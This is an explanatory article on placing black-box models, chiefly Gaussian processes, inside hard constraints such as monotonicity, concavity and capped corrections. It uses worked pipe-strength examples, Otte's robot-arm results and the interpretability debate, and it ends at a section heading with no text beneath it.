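# Black-box models inside known constraints: what can be proved about their behaviour

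## The proposal and the models it uses

Many of the models that engineers fit to data, such as large neural networks, are black boxes, meaning the link between their inputs and their output is too complex for a person to follow. One response is to try to explain the model's inner workings. Another is to build the model so that every function it can represent obeys a rule that engineers already trust, such as "a deeper corrosion defect never makes a pipe stronger". A person can then use the rule to work out limits on the model's predictions without understanding anything else about the model.

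A hard constraint is a condition that every function in the fitted model must meet. A soft constraint penalizes violations or makes them improbable, but still allows them. The difference matters in safety work because only a hard constraint rules violations out. The imposed constraints form a white box, the part of the model that its builders state openly and can reason about.

### DNV's case for constraints

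Agrell, Hafver and colleagues (2018), in *AI + Safety*, a position paper for the Norwegian risk-assurance company DNV, asked how learned models could safely inform decisions about systems whose failure would be catastrophic. Their argument starts from a shortage of data. A film-recommendation service can learn from millions of customers, and a bad recommendation does little harm, whereas a pipeline operator has few burst pipes to learn from and tries to prevent them.

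Agrell, Eldevik and colleagues addressed the same problem in a 2018 companion conference paper, *Pitfalls of machine learning for tail events in high risk environments*. A tail event is a rare outcome at the far end of a probability distribution, and in this setting it is usually bad. They objected that most machine learning relies on correlation, whereas a safety measure works only if it acts on a cause. The position paper repeats three difficulties from the companion paper. First, high stakes lower the tolerance for wrong predictions. Second, the most serious consequences tend to come from tail events, where data are scarcest and predictions least certain. Third, the models that fit complicated data well are often opaque, which makes them hard to falsify, because someone who cannot tell what a model implies in an untested region cannot say which observation would prove it wrong there.

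DNV researchers used golf to show why more data of the usual kind would not help. They simulated a professional tournament of 156 players and 18 holes, which gave about 8,500 shots, excluding putts. A model trained on those shots could recommend clubs reasonably well, because past shots are a good guide to which club suits a given distance. The researchers then moved the simulated tournament to the moon. On Earth, the pitching wedge, a steeply lofted club, gives the shortest shot of the set, partly because its heavy backspin creates lift that slows the ball's forward flight. The moon has almost no atmosphere, so spin has no effect, distance increases with launch angle up to 45 degrees, and the wedge hits the ball farthest. This reversal in the ranking of the clubs follows directly from the equation for a ball's flight, but a model could not learn it from the 8,500 shots.

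Engineers rarely have a complete equation for the system they worry about. More often, they know a partial fact about it. DNV's *Probabilistic machine learning for safety-critical applications*, the description of a follow-up project, gives the example "stronger material implies higher capacity". This has no numbers from which to predict a burst pressure, but it rules out the many functions in which capacity falls as the material gets stronger.

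The position paper lists three properties that a model for high-risk engineering should have. The first is flexibility, the ability to represent a broad class of functions without anyone fixing the formula beforehand. The second is constrainability, which means that an engineer can impose knowledge of the phenomenon on the model. The third is probabilistic inference, which means that the model outputs a distribution at each point rather than a single best guess. The paper argues that the third is essential because an average can hide a catastrophe, and a model that is right 99% of the time may be useless if an explosion falls in the remaining 1%.

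The paper also defines a transparent model as one where people can understand the relationship between inputs and output, and can understand the model's characteristic properties and limitations without explicit computation. Its example is linear regression. The only way to check an opaque model fully is to evaluate it at every possible input, which nobody can do. A figure shows the effect of constraints by drawing functions through three observations, first freely, then with an upper bound, then with a requirement to be monotone (never decreasing, or never increasing), and then with a requirement to be convex (curving upwards throughout). The upper bound caps the predictions. The other two constraints restrict the shape of the curve and can leave it very little room, depending on where the observations fall. According to the paper, combining several constraints is like "putting a black-box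 model inside a white box" and lets a person deduce bounds on the model's properties.

Constraints supply part of the second half of that definition and none of the first. A black box constrained to be monotone is still a black box, although a person knows one thing about it for certain. The paper does not prove any bounds. For the technical work, it cites Maatouk and Bay (2017), who built probabilistic models that obey an inequality at every input, and a 2007 thesis by Yu on putting prior knowledge into kernel-based learning. Agrell also took up the programme in work collected in the Oslo thesis *Probabilistic machine learning and phenomenological knowledge*, whose abstract describes the aim as "physically obedient machine learning models".

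Other writers use "white box" and "black box" differently. In *Structured Models with Gaussian Processes*, Kaiser (2021) uses "white-box model" to mean a causal theory with interpretable parts, in which flexible learned components fill the gaps where no expert can write the theory down. Kaiser's example is a wind farm, where experts know that gusts travel from turbine to turbine, but turbulence and terrain rule out an exact equation. Kaiser's white box is a structure with black boxes as components, whereas DNV's is a set of constraints around a single black box. Both approaches combine theory with data, but only DNV's gives limits that hold whatever the black box has learned.

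### Gaussian processes

Much of the work on such constraints, including DNV's own illustrations, uses Gaussian processes (GPs). *Gaussian Processes with Linear Operator Inequality Constraints* (Agrell, 2019) traces early applications to meteorology in the 1950s and to geostatistics, where the method is called kriging. Engineers now use GPs mainly as emulators, which are fast statistical substitutes for slow simulations or costly experiments. The DNV researchers, following the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, say an emulator should reproduce the known results exactly and quantify its uncertainty everywhere else. A GP can do both, often from only tens or hundreds of runs.

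A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite set of inputs, and the function's values there follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which is the bell curve extended to several quantities at once. Two ingredients fix the whole distribution. The mean function μ(x) is the expected output at x before any data arrive. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′, or how strongly knowledge of one bears on the other. A popular choice for a single input is the squared-exponential kernel,

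k(x, x′) = η² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ρ²),

where η sets how far the function strays from its mean, and ρ, the length-scale, sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs have little to do with each other.

Measurements turn this prior distribution into a posterior, the distribution that remains after conditioning on them. Suppose there are N measurements, collected in a vector y, each with Gaussian noise of variance σ². Let K be the N × N table of kernel values between the measured inputs, I the identity matrix, and k(z) the list of kernel values between a new input z and the measured ones. The posterior at z is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

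m(z) = μ(z) + k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ)

v(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

where the μ without an argument is the list of prior means at the measured inputs. The mean is the prior guess plus a weighted sum of the surprises in the data. The variance is the prior variance minus whatever the measurements explain. It does not contain y, so for a given kernel the stated uncertainty depends on where the measurements lie and not on what they turned out to be.

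An invented example illustrates the formulas. Let x be the depth of a corrosion defect, measured from a reference depth in convenient units, and let f(x) be the strength of the pipe relative to a typical value. Set μ = 0, η = ρ = 1 and σ = 0. One test, at x = 0, gives a strength of 1. For a defect at x = 1, the covariance with that test is exp(−1/2) = 0.607, and K is the single number 1. The predicted mean is therefore 0.607 × 1 = 0.607, the variance is 1 − 0.607² = 0.632, and the standard deviation is 0.80.

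A second test, at x = 2, gives a strength of 0.6. K now has ones on its diagonal and exp(−2) = 0.135 elsewhere. The new input, x = 1, is midway between the tests and has covariance 0.607 with each, so each gets the same weight, 0.607 / 1.135 = 0.534. The mean there becomes 0.534 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.855. The variance drops to 1 − 2 × 0.607 × 0.534 = 0.352, which gives a standard deviation of 0.59. The 95% credible interval, the central range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from −0.31 to 2.02.

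That interval conflicts with what is known about pipes. If strength falls with depth, and is 1 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 2, then at x = 1 it lies between 0.6 and 1, but the GP puts about 74% of its probability outside that range. The GP does worse beyond the data. At x = −3, a much shallower defect, the posterior mean is 0.01, so the model's best estimate is that this defect leaves the pipe far weaker than the one at x = 0, although the reported uncertainty is large. The arithmetic is correct, but far from the measurements a GP falls back on its prior, and this prior contains no information about corrosion.

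The reported uncertainty also depends on choices that two tests cannot settle. Doubling the length-scale to ρ = 2, with everything else unchanged, reduces the standard deviation at x = 1 from 0.59 to 0.17. Engineers usually choose the hyperparameters η, ρ and σ by finding the values that make the observed data most probable. With few data, those values can be unreliable, which makes the credible interval unreliable too.

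Sources differ on whether a GP counts as a black box. Beecks and Lange-Hegermann, in the magazine *ERCIM News* in 2026, recommend GPs as interpretable models for scientific discovery, and every step of the calculation above can be inspected. But with a few hundred measurements and ten inputs, nobody can tell from the weights whether the predicted strength ever rises with defect depth, so that model is opaque by DNV's definition.

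### The same kernel without probability

A second tradition uses kernels without probability. When one argument is fixed at a measured input, the kernel is a function of the other argument, a bump centred on that input. All weighted sums of such bumps, together with the limits of these sums, form a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each function in it has a size, the RKHS norm. For a sum of bumps with centres xᵢ and weights aᵢ, the square of the norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs (i, j).

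The norm grows when a function is large, and grows faster when it is rough. With the kernel of the pipe example, a function that drops from 1 to −1 over a distance of 2 has a norm of at least 1.52. If the same drop happens over a distance of 0.5, the norm is at least 4.13. A ceiling on the norm is therefore itself a constraint, because it rules out sudden changes.

The two traditions lead to the same formulas. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) explains that the posterior mean of a zero-mean GP fitted to noiseless data is exactly the function of smallest RKHS norm that passes through the data. The posterior standard deviation is also the largest error the prediction can make when the true function has an RKHS norm of 1. This error scales with the norm, so in the pipe example a true function of norm at most B differs from the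 prediction at x = 1 by no more than 0.59 × B. This guarantee involves no probability, but it requires a justified value of B.

The GP prior cannot justify a finite bound B on the function's RKHS norm. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the squared-exponential kernel, a function drawn from the GP lies outside the RKHS with probability one, so no finite B covers it. Kanagawa and colleagues argue that the GP and RKHS views are still compatible, because under suitable conditions the drawn function belongs to a slightly larger RKHS and functions in the original space approximate it well. This is reassuring for estimation, but a safety limit based on the worst-case bound still needs a separate justification for B, because the prior supports only the credible interval.

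### Slopes, and the trouble with inequalities

"Strength falls with depth" is a statement about slope, so the model needs to handle slopes as well as values. The difference between two jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, and a slope is a limit of scaled differences, so the derivative of a GP is also a GP wherever it exists. The same is true of other linear operations, which can be applied to a sum of functions term by term, such as second derivatives and integrals. For a linear operation 𝓛, the new mean is 𝓛 applied to μ, and the new kernel is 𝓛 applied to k twice, once in each argument. *GP-Recipe* (2025) derives both formulas from the definitions of mean and covariance by swapping the order of averaging and the linear operation.

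The swap is valid only under certain conditions. Matsumoto and Sullivan (2023), in *Images of Gaussian and other stochastic processes*, call the formulas almost folklore and observe that many users apply them to derivatives without checking that they hold. Their proof of the formulas requires, among other things, that the original process and its image both have finite average size in a suitable sense. They also give an example of a process whose mean is differentiable but whose derivative has no mean. That process is not Gaussian, and a GP with a squared-exponential kernel does have derivatives. However, *Linearly constrained Gaussian processes* (2017) notes that a GP with another standard kernel, Matérn-1/2, is not differentiable, so a slope constraint cannot be applied to it.

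In the pipe example, the kernel for the slope is (1 − (x − x′)²) k(x, x′). Before any tests, the slope at each depth has mean 0 and variance 1, so the curve is as likely to be rising as falling. After the two tests, the slope at x = 1 has mean −0.28 and standard deviation 0.39. Strength is therefore probably decreasing with depth at that point, but under the model there is still a 23% chance that it is increasing.

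If an engineer could measure the slope, the measurement would enter the posterior formulas like any other. The result would stay Gaussian, because conditioning a Gaussian distribution on an exact value of a linear quantity gives another Gaussian. Conditioning on the slope not being positive instead discards the 23% of probability above zero and rescales the rest. The resulting distribution, called a truncated Gaussian, stops abruptly at zero and has a tail only on the negative side. Its mean is about −0.43, down from −0.28 before the constraint.

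No choice of kernel avoids the problem. A Gaussian quantity with nonzero variance has some probability of violating any bound, so a model that always satisfies an inequality at an input where it is still uncertain is no longer a GP. This makes predictions harder to compute. One truncated quantity is easy to handle, but the probability that a hundred correlated slopes are all negative has no simple formula. Agrell derives the exact posterior when inequalities hold at a chosen set of inputs. It is a Gaussian whose mean is itself random and follows a truncated Gaussian in many dimensions, and computing predictions from it requires sampling. Ordinary GPs already require inverting the matrix K + σ²I, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements, and the sampling adds to that.

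### Kinds of constraint and where they enter

*A Survey of Constrained Gaussian Process Regression* (Swiler, Gulian and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by the type of knowledge each one imposes. The table follows the survey's main types and adds the limit on roughness.

| Constraint | What it requires of f | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | A chemical concentration stays between 0 and 1 |
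| Monotonicity | The first derivative in one input keeps its sign | Stronger material never lowers capacity |
| Convexity | The second derivative in one input is never negative | A load that rises ever more steeply with speed |
| Differential equation | 𝓛f equals a known function | Temperature obeys the heat equation |
| Limit on roughness | The slope, or the RKHS norm, stays under a ceiling | A response that cannot jump |

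Agrell shows that bounds, monotonicity and convexity can all be written as a(x) ≤ 𝓛f(x) ≤ b(x), where 𝓛f contains f and whichever of its derivatives matter, and a or b can be infinite if no limit is needed on that side. A single method can then impose several of these constraints together. Linear differential equations are equalities, so they avoid the truncation problem. An upper bound on the RKHS norm constrains the whole function at once and requires different mathematics.

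Imposing these constraints everywhere is harder. A rule about pipes holds at every depth, and a continuous range contains infinitely many depths, so constraining a GP means imposing infinitely many conditions on an infinite-dimensional space of functions. Swiler and colleagues organise the methods by where the constraint enters the calculation, and the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on this.

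The simplest place to impose a constraint is the output. For a quantity between 0 and 1, we can use a suitable curve to map the measurements onto the whole number line, fit an ordinary GP there, and map the predictions back. Every function the model produces then respects the bounds at every input. But the mapping back acts on each value separately, so it cannot make a non-monotone function monotone.

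The rule can also be built into the prior, by choosing a representation in which every function already obeys it. This suits linear differential equations particularly well. When the right-hand side is zero, any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution, so a kernel built from solutions produces only solutions. For inequalities, one can build the function from finitely many simple pieces, such as the segments of a spline, so that a finite set of conditions on the coefficients replaces the infinite set on the function. Maatouk and Bay's construction is of this kind.

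Constraints can also be built into the likelihood, the part of the model that links the function to noisy measurements. A likelihood that assigns no probability to impossible measurements keeps predicted measurements within bounds, though the underlying function may still go outside them. Some methods instead tune the hyperparameters until the posterior predictions look acceptable, but the posterior is still Gaussian, so an inequality imposed this way is soft. Occasionally the data alone are enough to enforce a constraint. As the survey reports, Salzmann and Urtasun proved for models with several outputs that if every measured output satisfies a linear equation, the posterior mean satisfies it too.

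The remaining route adds virtual observation points, which are inputs where the model must satisfy the constraint even though nothing has been measured there. It can handle every inequality in Agrell's notation, but it does not enforce the constraint between the points. Suppose that, in the pipe example, the slope must be zero or negative only at x = 1. Because x = 1 is exactly midway between the two tests, the strength and slope there are statistically independent, so ruling out positive slopes does not change the distribution of the strength at that point. The chance of a strength that no weakening pipe could have is still 74%.

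## What a constraint proves whatever model is inside

A constraint that holds at every input has much stronger consequences than one that holds at a few chosen points. Deriving these consequences takes only arithmetic, which is the same whether the predictions come from a Gaussian process, a neural network or a lookup table.

### Envelopes from three data points

In a new pipe example, x is the thickness of the pipe wall as a share of the design thickness, and f(x) is the pipe's strength as a share of the design strength. A pipe with no wall has no strength, so f(0) = 0. Two tests, which we treat as exact for now, give f(0.5) = 0.6 and f(1) = 1. An engineer wants to know the strength at x = 0.25, where corrosion has removed three quarters of the wall, and at x = 1.2, where the wall is 20% thicker than designed. The envelope at an input is the range of values f could take there while fitting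 the data and meeting the constraint.

If the joints between pipe sections always fail at 1.2, no function can exceed 1.2 at x = 0.25 or anywhere else. The data do not tighten this upper bound, and there is no lower bound.

Monotonicity lets us use the test data to bound f at untested points. If a thicker wall never makes a pipe weaker, f(0.25) is at least f(0) and at most f(0.5), so it lies in [0, 0.6]. The test at x = 1 shows that f(1.2) is at least 1, but monotonicity gives no upper bound there because there is no test at a larger x.

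A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function can change per unit of input. Suppose the constant is 2 and tests show that f(0) = 0 and f(0.5) = 0.6. Then f(0.25) can differ from each of these values by at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The first test puts it in [−0.5, 0.5] and the second in [0.1, 1.1], so the envelope at 0.25 is their overlap, [0.1, 0.5]. At x = 1.2, the nearest test gives the range [0.6, 1.4].

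Concavity means that each extra bit of wall adds no more strength than the bit before, so a straight line between two points on the curve never rises above it. The line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.6) has height 0.3 at x = 0.25, so f(0.25) is at least 0.3. The line from the unknown point (0.25, f(0.25)) to (1, 1) gives the upper bound. At x = 0.5, a third of the way along, its height is (2/3)f(0.25) + 1/3. This cannot exceed the measured 0.6, so f(0.25) is at most 0.4.

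The same reasoning gives a ceiling at x = 1.2. The line through the two tests has slope 0.8 and reaches 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.16 there, and a concave curve cannot rise above it. Concavity gives no floor at x = 1.2, because the curve could fall arbitrarily steeply after x = 1. Monotonicity keeps the curve from falling below 1, its value at x = 1, so the two constraints together give the range [1, 1.16].

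| Constraint | At x = 0.25 | Same, tests off by up to 0.05 | At x = 1.2 | Same, tests off by up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of 1.2 | at most 1.2 | at most 1.2 | at most 1.2 | at most 1.2 |
| Monotone | 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.65 | at least 1 | at least 0.95 |
| Lipschitz constant of 2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.55 to 1.45 |
| Concave | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.275 to 0.5 | at most 1.16 | at most 1.25 |
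| Monotone and concave | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.275 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.16 | 0.95 to 1.25 |

For every finite limit in the table, some function meets the constraint and reaches the limit exactly. Narrowing the ranges would therefore take more data or another constraint.

Two constraints together can give a higher floor than either gives alone. If we set monotonicity aside and assume only that strength is concave and never negative for walls up to x = 2, concavity alone gives no floor at x = 1.2, and non-negativity alone gives a floor of 0. Together they give 0.8, because the curve must lie on or above the straight line from (1, 1) to its point at x = 2, where strength is at least 0. *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation* (2017) describes kinky inference, a general framework by Calliess in which users can likewise enter known bounds on the function alongside its Lipschitz constant.

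In the columns for inexact tests, each strength test may be off by 0.05 either way, while f(0) = 0 stays exact. Most limits move by 0.05 or less. The concave ceiling at x = 0.25 moves by 0.1 because it comes from extending a line beyond the two tests, which magnifies their errors. It moves this far when the true strength is 0.65 at x = 0.5 and 0.95 at x = 1.

All this requires a known limit on the noise. An example in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) has noise of up to 0.5 and assumes a limit of 0.7 to compute the bounds, although the prediction doesn't require a limit. Gaussian noise has no limit, so no envelope is certain to hold. If the errors of the two strength tests are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.025, both stay within 0.05 about 91% of the time, and the wider envelopes hold with at least that probability.

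The Lipschitz constant also needs a source. The steepest slope between neighbouring data points is 1.2, but exact data can only show slopes at or below the true maximum. Using 1.2 as the constant would shrink the envelope at x = 0.25 to the single value 0.3, and three data points cannot justify that certainty. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) notes that the bounds require at least an upper limit on the true constant, and that several researchers have estimated the constant from data because they had no such limit.

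### Bounds on the model and bounds on the world

These calculations all apply to any function that fits the data and obeys the rule, whether or not it comes from a model. An engineer may care about two such functions, the one the model has learned and the one that governs real pipes.

The proof about the learned function depends on how people built the model. If every function the model can represent is concave, and the fitted model reproduces the data, its prediction at x = 0.25 must lie between 0.3 and 0.4, whatever anyone later discovers about pipes. If the fitted model misses the data slightly, a user can calculate the model's values at 0, 0.5 and 1 and repeat the arithmetic with those. An average of concave functions is also concave, so the mean prediction of a probabilistic model stays within the limits whenever every function it might draw does.

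The proof for real pipes assumes only that the constraint is true of pipes and that the measurements are right, so it doesn't depend on the model. When the conditions for both proofs hold, the real strength and the prediction both lie in the envelope between 0.3 and 0.4, and a prediction of 0.35 can be wrong by at most 0.05. If the constraint is false, the real strength may fall outside that envelope even though the prediction is still inside it.

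Some constraints state how a model should behave rather than how the world is. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) proposes monotonicity constraints to make models respect social norms, even where biased data point the other way. A lender might decide, for example, that a longer record of repaid loans must never count against an applicant. A mismatch with the data is no objection to such a constraint, because its whole purpose is to bound the model. According to the paper, these constraints can lower accuracy on biased test data, though accuracy changed little in its three experiments on real data.

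The two kinds of bound also differ when there are many inputs. Monotonicity gives a floor at a point only if some test had lower or equal values in every input. Suppose there are ten inputs and 300 tests spread at random, and the point of interest is at the centre of the range. Each test has one chance in 1,024 of qualifying, so about three times in four there is no floor. This limits what anyone can prove about the real system but not what they can prove about the model, because they can query the model at any input, including untested ones.

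### A capped correction to a readable formula

The plainest way to build a limit into a model is to cap part of its output. Clemens Otte of Siemens did this in 2013. In safety-related control, as Otte (2013), in *Safe and Interpretable Machine Learning*, put it, a model has to be correct for all possible combinations of inputs and not only for those in the data. Readable formulas are easier to check in this way but tend to be less accurate. Otte, in *Learning Regression Models with Guaranteed Error Bounds*, therefore started from a readable formula a(x) and added a correction r(x) from a GP trained on the formula's errors, with a cap on the correction:

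f(x) = a(x) + max(min(r(x), γ), −γ)

γ is a positive number that the builder chooses. With γ = 10, a correction of 7 passes through unchanged, a correction of 23 becomes 10, and a correction of −40 becomes −10. The second term always lies between −γ and γ, so f(x) is never more than γ away from a(x). This proof assumes nothing about the GP, so it would still hold if someone trained the GP on corrupted data or replaced it with a neural network.

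Otte tried the idea on the SARCOS benchmark, a set of recordings from a seven-joint robot arm. The task is to predict the torque at one joint from 21 inputs, with 44,484 training examples and 4,449 test examples. The formula came from Eureqa, a program that evolves candidate equations and keeps those that fit best. It has 11 terms, and its largest coefficient, 25.31, is on the fifteenth input. The correction came from an approximate GP that uses all the training examples but places its kernels on only 4,000 of them. The error in the table is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the torque, so a model that always predicted the average torque would score about 1. The interpretability ratings are Otte's own judgement, not the result of a user test.

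| Model | Error | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of rigid bodies | 0.104 | very high |
| Linear regression on all 21 inputs | 0.075 | high |
| Readable formula alone | 0.062 | very high |
| Sum of 21 spline functions | 0.059 | moderate |
| Decision tree with 35 linear models | 0.033 | moderate |
| Ordinary GP on 4,000 examples | 0.0183 | none |
| Approximate GP alone | 0.0111 | none |
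| Formula with correction, γ = 5 | 0.0222 | high |
| Formula with correction, γ = 10 | 0.0132 | high |
| Formula with correction, γ = 15 | 0.0109 | moderate |
| Formula with correction, no cap | 0.0099 | none |

A tighter cap reduces accuracy because it blocks large corrections even where they are right. Compared with no cap, the error is 10% higher at γ = 15, a third higher at γ = 10, and more than twice as high at γ = 5. Even so, the tightest cap keeps about three quarters of the improvement over the formula alone, and γ = 10 keeps 94%. Torques in the training data range from −108.5 to 107.7, so a deviation of 10 is less than a tenth of the largest values.

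A reader can also work out whether the correction could reverse an effect shown by the formula. With the other inputs at their averages, raising the fifteenth input by one standard deviation raises the formula's output by 25.3. Meanwhile, the correction could fall by at most 2γ, from γ to −γ. With γ = 10, it could fall by at most 20, so the predicted torque must still rise by at least 5.3. With γ = 15, it could fall by as much as 30, so the predicted torque is no longer certain to rise.

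The guarantee limits how far the combined model can be from the formula, not from the true torque. Otte's argument assumes that someone has verified the formula. If experts could show that the formula is never wrong by more than δ, the combined model would never be wrong by more than δ + γ, but nobody supplied a δ for the robot arm. The correction makes the typical error much smaller, but it raises the guaranteed limit on the error by γ. Being easy to interpret also doesn't make a formula accurate. The physics model was among the easiest to interpret and had the largest error. Otte attributed this to the arm being light and hydraulically driven, which breaks some of the rigid-body assumptions.

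### Does bounded behaviour count as interpretability?

Agrell and colleagues wrote that imposing constraints can help make an opaque model more transparent. Otte's capped model is a fair test of this claim. With γ = 10, a user can say that the predicted torque is always within 10 of a two-line formula. But if the correction for one movement is 7, the only explanation for why it is not −3 is a weighted sum over 4,000 stored examples, which no person can follow.

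Monotonicity permits more than this when the output is a category. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for finding a guaranteed reason for a single output of a black box that is monotone in every input. In its example, a model grades students from A to F on four marks, each from 0 to 10. The model predicts an A for a student with 10 for the quiz, 10 for the exam, 5 for homework and 0 for an optional project.

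The method frees one mark at a time. It queries the model with that mark set once to 0 and once to 10. If the two grades agree, every value in between must give the same grade, because the model is monotone, and the mark stays free. If they differ, the mark goes back to its actual value. Setting the quiz to 0 lowers the grade to C, and setting the exam to 0 lowers it to E, so both marks stay fixed. Homework and then the project can take any value without changing the A. After eight queries, the user knows that 10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam are enough for an A, whatever the other marks are.

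On two small datasets, Anchor, an explanation tool that does not use monotonicity, made an average of 1,217 and 2,967 calls to the model, compared with 24 and 16 for the new method. Anchor's reasons were insufficient in 64.1% of cases on one dataset and 18.8% on the other, because some inputs matched the reasons but received a different prediction.

A monotone model of pipe strength with a threshold for safe operation is a classifier of this kind, so an engineer could obtain the same sort of reason for a verdict of "safe". The reason is exact, but it is only part of what people usually want from an explanation, because it identifies facts that suffice for the output without showing how the model combines them. In the grading example, it does not show that the exam counts twice as much as the quiz.

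*MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) argues that complex models are hard to interpret because their inputs interact, and that monotonicity lets people reason about one input's effect independently of the others. This is true of the effect's direction but not its size. For example, f(x, y) = xy is monotone in both inputs between 0 and 1, but raising x from 0 to 1 adds nothing when y = 0 and adds 1 when y = 1.

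In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for a much stricter standard, that people should be able to understand a model throughout. She mainly criticizes the practice of fitting a second, simpler model to explain a black box. She argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) repeats the objection that these methods only approximate a system's outputs. This objection does not apply to hard constraints, because a statement that the model never decreases in x is exactly true at every input, even though it describes the model incompletely.

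Rudin lists monotonicity and physical constraints among the things that can make a model interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines an interpretable model as one whose field-specific constraints help people understand it. The disagreement with DNV is therefore one of degree. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models, in which people can see how all the inputs work together, to "lightly constrained" models, such as one whose output must increase with one of its inputs.

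A light constraint may not show users what a model leaves out, as another of Rudin's examples illustrates. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors but not the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Judges could have seen the omission in a readable model, but not from a guarantee that more past arrests never lower the score. Rudin also reports that three short rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

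The case for readable models depends on how much accuracy they give up. Rudin argues that the loss is often negligible when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, because limited data usually leave many models that fit almost equally well, and a large enough collection of these is likely to contain a simple one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes from this argument that interpretable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions.

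Recent measurements partly support the argument. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Averaged over their real datasets, four kinds of black box scored 0.917, and a model that adds up one curve per input scored 0.900. The robot arm is a less favourable case, because the readable formula's error was six times that of the uncapped combination. Rudin proposes a rule against deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well, but that rule would not have excluded the black box here.

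Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning, as explanations from human experts often are. They value what they call functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how an output will change when the inputs do. A hard monotone constraint provides some of this understanding directly, without the risk of an inaccurate explanation.

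In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) comes closest to defending DNV's position, arguing that opaque algorithms are acceptable when people know their training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries well enough to confine them to settings where they cannot do unacceptable harm. Robbins calls this confinement an envelope, meaning a limit on how the machine is used, not a range of values. On this view, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is harmless because every output is a legal move, whatever the reasoning behind it. In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) studied an organisation that used such methods to deploy models it could not explain, and found that success depended on people and procedures as well as technical limits.

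Robbins concedes two points that also apply to mathematical constraints. A confined machine may still be very bad at its job, just as a prediction can obey every constraint and be far from the truth. And some decisions require an explanation however tightly the machine is confined. A person refused a loan deserves one, but Robbins thinks none is needed from a program that detects skin cancer better than dermatologists do.

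Engineers responsible for pipes have to decide when to trust a model's prediction. Suppose that the corroded pipe at x = 0.25 must bear a load of 0.25. If strength really is concave in wall thickness, the pipe's strength is at least 0.3, so it can bear the load and the engineer doesn't need the model. If the load is 0.35, the envelope includes strengths both above and below the load. The engineer then has to rely on the part of the model that nobody can read, and Rudin's objection applies in full.

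## Pipeline burst pressure: constraints checked at selected points

An envelope is certain only if the constraint holds at every input, which is hard to ensure for a Gaussian process. In 2019 Agrell, then at the University of Oslo and DNV GL (now DNV), used a method that imposes the constraint at only a finite number of inputs, chosen to make violations elsewhere less likely. Agrell tried it on the pressure that a corroded pipeline can hold before it bursts.

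### Conditioning on slopes at chosen points

Agrell writes constraints as a(x) ≤ 𝓛f(x) ≤ b(x), where 𝓛 is a linear operation that can produce a list, so one statement can express several constraints. Suppose a pipe's strength, f, rises with the grade of steel, x₁, and falls with defect depth, x₂. Then 𝓛f is the pair of slopes (∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂), the lower limits are (0, −∞) and the upper limits are (∞, 0). The limits a and b can also vary with x or apply to only part of the input range.

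Agrell imposes these limits at virtual observation points and then computes predictions in two stages. The first stage concerns C, the list of values that 𝓛f takes at the virtual points. Given the measurements y, C is Gaussian, and the constraint removes every value of C outside the limits, which leaves a truncated Gaussian. The second stage treats a value of C as if someone had measured it. The function at a new input z is then Gaussian, with mean

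μ(z) + A(C − 𝓛μ) + B(y − μ)

and a variance that depends on neither C nor y. A and B are weights calculated from the kernel. Since C is uncertain, the final prediction averages over its truncated distribution.

The first pipe example, in which x was defect depth, shows the effect of the weights. Two exact tests gave a strength of 1 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 2, and a single virtual point at x = 1 had no effect on the prediction there. Suppose we instead rule out positive slopes at the two tested depths. Given slopes u at x = 0 and v at x = 2, the mean strength at x = 1 is 0.723 + 0.344(u − v), with a standard deviation of 0.18. Averaging over the permitted slopes gives a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.855 and 0.59 before. The probability of a strength outside the possible range of 0.6 to 1 falls from 74% to 52%.

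Meanwhile, the probability that strength is rising at x = 1 increases from 23% to 68%. The pipe loses only 0.4 of its strength between the two tests, so a smooth curve that falls steeply at both ends has to rise in the middle. A third virtual point at x = 1 stops this and lowers the probability of an impossible strength to 40%. A constraint at one input can therefore make violations more likely at another, so anyone adding points has to recheck the whole range after each one.

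Agrell also adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 10⁻⁶ to each virtual observation. Virtual points that lie close together carry nearly the same information, which would otherwise make the matrices almost impossible to invert accurately. With the noise, the constraint is enforced only approximately, even at the virtual points, but Agrell considers the error negligible.

### Sampling, and choosing the points

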